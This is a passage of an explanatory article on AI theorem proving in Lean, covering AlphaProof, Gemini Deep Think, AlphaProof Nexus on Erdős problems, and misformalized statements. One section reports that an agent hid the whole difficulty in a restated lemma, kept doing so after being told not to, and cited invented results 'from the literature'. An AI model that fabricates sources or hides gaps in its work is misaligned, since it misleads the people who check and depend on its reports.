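      (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊(i : ℝ) * a⌋}
    = {a : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ a = k} := by
  sorry
```

The first set contains every real number with the required property, and the second contains the even integers. A proof that the sets are equal, which would replace the final `sorry`, has to show that every even integer has the property and that no other real number does.

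Contestants have to find the answer themselves, so the experts left the second set blank. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidate answers for each such problem. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each candidate. For example, "all the integers" is wrong because a = 1 does not satisfy the problem's condition. AlphaProof eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

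Once Lean accepts a finished proof, the two sets are equal, provided the kernel and Lean's standard axioms are sound. Somebody still has to check that the first set matches the question. Lean has another rounding function, ⌊x⌋₊, that turns every negative number into 0. If an expert had used it by mistake, every negative a would have satisfied the condition, because all the terms would be 0. AlphaProof could then have proved a different answer, and Lean would have accepted the proof.

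Someone also has to check that the second set answers the problem, because copying the first set into the blank would make the theorem true by definition without showing which numbers work.

### Days instead of hours

The most common objection to calling this a silver medal is that contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, while AlphaProof took days on a large number of chips. This difference makes the comparison with students invalid, but it doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct, and Kohli's argument depends only on their correctness.

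The objection that humans translated the problems is harder to dismiss. Hubert and colleagues reply that they consulted the judges, who mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems, and that many contestants also receive the problems in translation. But translating a problem into Lean can take mathematical work, whereas a translator can put it into French without understanding how to solve it. The experts tried throughout the first day to translate Problem 5 and failed. In a side experiment, though, DeepMind's own translation system produced correct versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so the human help probably made little difference on those three.

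A formal statement can also make a problem easier by including the final answer. *Discover and Prove* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calls this "Easy Mode" when benchmarks do it, because it spares the system part of the work that human contestants must do. DeepMind avoided this at the IMO by leaving the answers blank, but some of its Putnam results have the problem. In an example from the 2000 contest, printed in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the theorem AlphaProof received already contained the answer.

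Different teams can also write different Lean versions of the same problem, which makes their results hard to compare. Before the 2025 results came out, Myers posted public versions of that year's problems. In *IMO 2025 problem statements* (Myers, 2025), he wrote that teams reporting formal results without agreeing on a common version would have "earned criticism for evading comparability".

### Gold in plain language

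A year later DeepMind got a better score without Lean. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that an LLM called Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO and scored 35 points. It worked from the official problem statements and wrote informal proofs within the students' time limit. IMO coordinators graded the proofs, but the IMO said that its review didn't validate the system that produced them. Kohli also advised this project, along with Quoc Le.

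So it is reasonable to ask whether formal proof was a detour. The AlphaProof paper still says that the IMO "has so far remained out of reach for current LLMs", although Deep Think's result was nearly four months old when *Nature* published the paper.

The two scores come from different exams, so they don't measure progress precisely. The research group Epoch AI, in *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, argued that the 2025 gold showed little new ability. Deep Think had already solved a medium-hard problem from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and it failed to solve the one extremely hard problem on the IMO paper. Still, Deep Think worked from the problems' original wording and finished in a few hours, which was a big practical improvement on 2024.

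In a September 2025 podcast interview, published by Google as *Listen to a discussion on how AI can power scientific breakthroughs* (2025), Kohli said that the formal work helped produce the informal success. He said the team used proofs from AlphaProof to help train Deep Think. Lean had already checked these proofs, so a system like AlphaProof can supply huge numbers of correct worked examples without anyone marking them. He was less sure whether practice in mathematics also improves a model's reasoning on other subjects, and called that an empirical question.

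This is plausible, but nobody outside Google can tell how much the proofs helped. Luong and Lockhart mention "theorem-proving data" among the training material but don't name AlphaProof as its source, and they don't compare models trained with and without it. They also gave Deep Think a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints about the IMO.

Training a model on correct examples doesn't guarantee that its next proof will be correct. By Kohli's standard, people could trust Deep Think's five solutions because the coordinators had read them.

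Shortly before the contest, Myers (2025) wrote on a Lean discussion forum that fair marking would require the coordinators who marked the students' work on a problem to mark the AI's informal attempts too. He wrote that an AI that makes many attempts should have to choose the best ones itself, because people who pick from a hundred attempts are doing part of the work. He thought formal attempts were easier to mark if only full solutions count, as long as the formal statements are correct. People then have to check only one statement per problem, however many proofs the system tries.

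Informal proofs are clearly easier to read. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the graders found most of Deep Think's solutions easy to follow. AlphaProof's proofs can be close to unreadable. Its proof of a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral, included in Hubert and colleagues' supplement, has a step that considers separately the case where there are no real numbers and the case where there are some. Lean accepts this step because it is valid, even though it is pointless.

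Some mathematicians want a proof to be more than easy to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, took up proof assistants after he stopped trusting many of his colleagues on technical details. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a 2026 post on his Xena Project blog, he recalls that his first question about a new counterexample was whether anyone had formalized it in Lean. At first, nobody had. An informal argument can spread before anyone has formally checked it.

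By February 2026, Deep Think had moved on from olympiad problems to professional research problems, with expert mathematicians and scientists directing it (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026). DeepMind also kept developing AlphaProof and made it a tool that a larger system could call.

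## AlphaProof Nexus and formal proofs of open problems in 2026

AlphaProof Nexus is the larger system that calls on AlphaProof, and DeepMind used it on unsolved problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) described the system in May 2026, and *Science* later published the paper. Kohli is the second-last of its 20 authors and one of two corresponding authors. The other, Swarat Chaudhuri, led the work, and the paper credits Kohli with "sponsorship and technical and strategic direction".

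### Editing until no `sorry` remains

A mathematician gives the system a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. Markers in the file show which parts the system may change. It can add lemmas (smaller results that help prove the theorem), but it can't alter the theorem. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean's compiler checks it, and any error message goes back to Gemini, which tries another edit. If a session ends with a `sorry` still in the file, Gemini records its findings in a comment, and the next session starts from there. The loop stops when no `sorry` remains and a separate program, SafeVerify, confirms that the file proves the original theorem and adds no axioms.

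The basic agent consists of many independent copies of this loop. Tsoukalas and colleagues also built a version that can send unproved lemmas to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. A disproof is useful because it shows that Gemini's plan depends on a false lemma.

Another version adds an evolutionary search like AlphaEvolve's, so that the copies share a database of partial proofs. AlphaEvolve can score every program it tries, but a Lean proof is either complete or incomplete, so two unfinished attempts can't be compared that way. The team had a cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, rank up to seven attempts at a time by how promising they looked, and converted the rankings into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. New sessions usually start from a highly rated attempt.

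The full agent has both AlphaProof and evolutionary search, and the team used it for the main experiments.

### Nine statements out of 353

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. By February 2026, an open-source project had written 353 Lean statements based on them. The full agent tried all 353 statements and settled nine, or 2.5%.

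Some of the nine are parts or variants of the same problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count seven distinct problems among them and consider four (26, 125, 152 and 846) unambiguously resolved. The agent settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138, so both remain open. Bloom's site now lists Problem 741 as solved, but part of the answer depends on what Erdős meant by "density".

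The agent also worked on conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Gemini picked 500 that looked interesting and suitable and translated them into Lean. Eight were dropped after a software upgrade, and the agent proved 44 of the remaining 492. In other work, it settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years, and found a better parameter schedule for an optimization algorithm, along with a proof that it works.

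Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing. That figure excludes the 344 failed searches, which Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge were a significant expense. If every search had cost $300, the whole run would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each statement solved. The actual cost may well be higher, because each failed search ran to the limit of 3,000 sessions.

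After the main run, the team tried all four agents on the nine solved statements. The basic agent solved all nine. This surprised the researchers, because simple loops had done poorly on contest problems when the team was planning the project. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on Problems 125 and 138, two of the harder problems, but cost about twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof on its own solved none, even with about 64 TPU-hours per problem. The basic agent also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models.

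This comparison favours the full agent, because it had already solved the nine statements. Nobody knows whether the basic agent would have solved some of the other 344. Even so, the results suggest that most of the progress since 2024 came from better LLMs using Lean's error messages to correct their mistakes, and much less from AlphaProof's specialized training.

### Erdős problem 125

Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13. Let B be the same kind of set in base 4, beginning 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21. The set A + B contains every sum of a number from A and a number from B. It includes every number from 0 to 61 but not 62, because the largest numbers below 62 in A and B are 40 and 21, which add up to only 61.

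The problem asks whether A + B keeps a fixed share of the numbers however far one counts. More exactly, it asks whether the set has positive lower density, where the lower density of a set S is

lim inf |S ∩ {1, …, N}| / N as N → ∞

This is the lowest level that the share keeps coming back to. The question had been open since 1996, and the agent proved that the answer is no.

The proof depends on powers of 3 and 4 that are nearly equal, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256. Let M be the smaller of two such powers, 3ᵏ and 4ᵐ. Each number in A consists of its last k digits and the part above them, and each number in B consists of its last m digits and the part above them. The last k digits of a number in A are worth at most (3ᵏ − 1)/2, about half of M, because none of them is a 2. The last m digits of a number in B are worth at most (4ᵐ − 1)/3, about a third of M.

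So every number in A + B is M times a smaller member of A + B, plus a remainder that is at most

C = |4ᵐ − 3ᵏ| · N₀ + (3ᵏ − 1)/2 + (4ᵐ − 1)/3

for sums below M · N₀. If the two powers are close enough, the first term is tiny and C is only about five sixths of M. The share of numbers below M · N₀ that belong to A + B is then at most (C + 1)/M times the share below N₀. The agent's proof needs this factor to be only 0.99 or less. Because ln 4/ln 3 is irrational, there are always closer pairs of powers further out, so the argument can start again from the new, larger scale. After r rounds the share is at most 0.99ʳ, which tends to zero.

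Tsoukalas and colleagues print a shortened log of one successful session. Gemini guessed that the answer was no and wrote a plan with four lemmas, three of which AlphaProof proved in ten minutes. The fourth, that A + B has lower density zero, restated the whole problem. Gemini labeled it "too monolithic" and split it up. One new lemma is that powers of 3 and 4 get as close as desired, and another bounds the sums at those scales. Together they imply the original lemma. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved the rest in under three minutes.

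The agent had already solved another version of the question. The original wording was "density", and the Lean statement used natural density, which exists only if the share settles to a single value. The share of numbers that begin with the digit 1, for example, keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, so that set has no natural density, although its lower density is positive. The agent's proof of the natural-density version revealed the ambiguity. The wording on Bloom's site is now "lower density", and the agent solved that version too. The upper density of A + B, the highest level its share keeps returning to, could still be positive.

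### When the Lean statement is wrong

The mix-up over density is a mild case of misformalization. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports a more striking one, which arose when a simpler proof-writing agent built at Meta was tested on the same collection of Lean statements. The agent produced a valid disproof of the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in the early 2000s, because that version left out a hypothesis.

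The collection is Formal Conjectures, an open-source project led by DeepMind. In *Formal Conjectures*, Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues (2026) sort 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed. In 252, the original wording was clear and the person or program translating it made the mistake. One statement required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, but Lean treats a polynomial as having infinitely many coefficients, which are all 0 past a certain point. Since 0 is even, no polynomial could meet the condition. In most of the others, the source relied on an unstated convention or somebody had miscopied the problem from an earlier paper.

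Expert review was the main safeguard for the Erdős problems. For each problem the agent solved, specialists on the team compared the Lean statement with the original question. They did not have to check the rest.

The OEIS conjectures needed another safeguard because Gemini had written the Lean statements. Before trying a conjecture, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" showing that the Lean definition gave the sequence's first few terms. A definition that starts one term late would fail this test. The test can't catch a definition that matches the first terms but is wrong later, or a mistake in the conjecture itself, so people also reviewed the statements. The 44 successes include only conjectures whose statements passed this review and that nobody had proved before.

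Firsching and colleagues audited 100 statements from their own collection and found at least 14 that didn't match their sources, even though human review is compulsory there. Seven had small changes of meaning that left the problem at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three made a weaker claim than intended. Weaker claims can make a system look successful when it isn't. They made up 3% of the audited statements, while the agent settled only 2.5% of the Erdős statements it tried. When real successes are that rare, even a few defective statements could make up much of the total, so the experts' check of each solved problem is essential.

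A proof can pass Lean's check without answering the question a mathematician meant to ask. Problem 57 on a well-known list by the mathematician Ben Green asks whether two particular spaces of functions are the same. The agent solved a version with real-valued functions, and Lean checked the proof, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued functions. The agent couldn't immediately solve that version. A numerical search suggested a counterexample using the cyclic group with three elements. The team wrote a Lean statement saying that it was a counterexample, and the agent proved the statement in Lean, which answered Green's intended question.

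### How the failed attempts failed

Tsoukalas and colleagues also looked at the best unfinished attempts on a random sample of problems the agent didn't solve. Often the agent had moved the entire difficulty into one lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words, and left that lemma as a `sorry`. Telling the model not to do this didn't stop it. The first plan for Problem 125 had the same fault, but Gemini broke the lemma up.

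In other attempts, the agent left a lemma unproved and claimed it was an established result from the literature. The team checked and found that the agent had invented these results. Both habits are dangerous in an informal proof, where a reader may accept "by a known theorem" without checking, but in Lean the missing step stays visible as a `sorry`.

### Two related projects

Kohli is also listed last among the 11 authors on *Formal Conjectures*, which now holds 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open research problems. Mathematicians can post a problem there once for every AI system to try, and the wording is fixed before anyone has a proof to defend. The collection has already been useful outside DeepMind. Firsching and colleagues report that Lean verified a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about polynomial maps, using a statement already in the collection. OpenAI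 also used the collection's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, almost unchanged, for its proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), on which Kohli is again the last author, describes a workspace that supports the parts of research that come before a finished proof. A coordinating agent agrees on a question with the mathematician and gives other agents jobs such as searching the literature or writing code. The agents record failed approaches and write a working paper, with margin notes where their reviewers couldn't agree that an argument holds. The system scored 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems whose answers a program can check, which was a record at the time. But it doesn't yet include AlphaProof, and all its proofs are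 informal, so people still have to read them.

### The picture in December 2026

Tsoukalas and colleagues expected the full agent's advantage to shrink as LLMs improved. By October, Moalla and colleagues had found a simpler design that did better even with the same LLM. Their agent, h1, uses neither evolutionary search nor AlphaProof, but gives the model better tools for searching Mathlib and testing fragments of a proof. On five Erdős problems, one long attempt by h1 succeeded more often than three attempts by DeepMind's basic agent, and at a lower average cost per success. It was also more cost-effective than the full agent. With a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 settled eight of 236 statements listed as open.

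Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure ones that needed only small changes to known techniques. He makes an exception for a few famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, and calls their solution a watershed. For a harder test, he and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI chose 68 problems that were open in August 2026 and whose solutions would each merit a paper in a leading journal. They gave five AI systems $300 per problem and required a Lean proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that these scores may understate the systems' mathematical ability, because a system can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean, especially if Mathlib lacks the background theory.

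In December DeepMind began to formalize the existing literature. Noles reports in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that it released Lean versions of nearly 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science. According to the home page of Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, Lean's kernel has checked the code, but people still need to verify whether the statements match the papers. The page doesn't mention Kohli.

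According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026), the Lean versions of 1,109 papers are flagged because a key claim turned out to be false. DeepMind warns that a flag doesn't mean the paper is wrong. AI agents reviewed the translations, and according to the records, nobody has yet contacted the papers' authors. Even human-reviewed statements in *Formal Conjectures* often had errors, so many of these flags are probably due to bad translations. Some may well reflect real mistakes, and it would take a specialist to tell which.

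DeepMind also proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture that month. Whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorization. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted, among other things, the average number of elements in the class group whose fifth power is the identity. For imaginary quadratic fields, the systems built on the square root of a negative number, they predicted an average of exactly 2, and the new proof confirms it.

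This proof came from Cogentic and Aletheia2, two multi-agent systems other than AlphaProof Nexus. They used an internal version of Gemini 4, and their only human collaborator was the mathematician Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Cogentic also wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean. DeepMind had not published that code by 5 December, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (2026). Until it does, outsiders can check the result only by reading the papers, which total 261 pages.

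### Proof and understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They argue that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

Kohli's co-authors largely share this view of mathematics. Zheng and colleagues cite the mathematician William Thurston's argument that mathematics aims to advance human understanding, and they designed their system around that idea. Tsoukalas and colleagues go further, claiming that formal proof search can itself help people understand. Their collaborators reported learning even from the agent's failed attempts, because Lean had already checked the finished parts and they could concentrate on the gaps. The claim is plausible, but it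 is based on the impressions of people who worked with the team, some of whom co-wrote the paper.

The variant of Problem 138 is a good example in their favour. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that every colouring of the numbers 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. Erdős asked whether the gap between W(k) and W(k + 1) grows without limit. The agent proved that the gap is always at least k.

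Its argument starts with a colouring of the numbers below W(k) that has no such run of k, and adds k more numbers one at a time. Each new number becomes red unless that would complete a red run of k + 1, in which case it becomes blue. This can fail only if the same new number would extend both a red run and a blue run of length k. Suppose the red run has steps of size r and the blue run steps of size b. Both sizes must be less than k, so going back from the new number by b steps along the red run or r steps along the blue run leads to the same earlier number, which would have to be both red and blue.

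A reader can follow this without knowing Lean because several of the paper's authors translated the code into prose. One of them was Gergely Bérczi, who according to Aarhus University was the first research mathematician to work with the system. When the team posted the result on Bloom's site, Bloom noticed that the same argument gives a more general bound and asked what it could prove with more than two colours.
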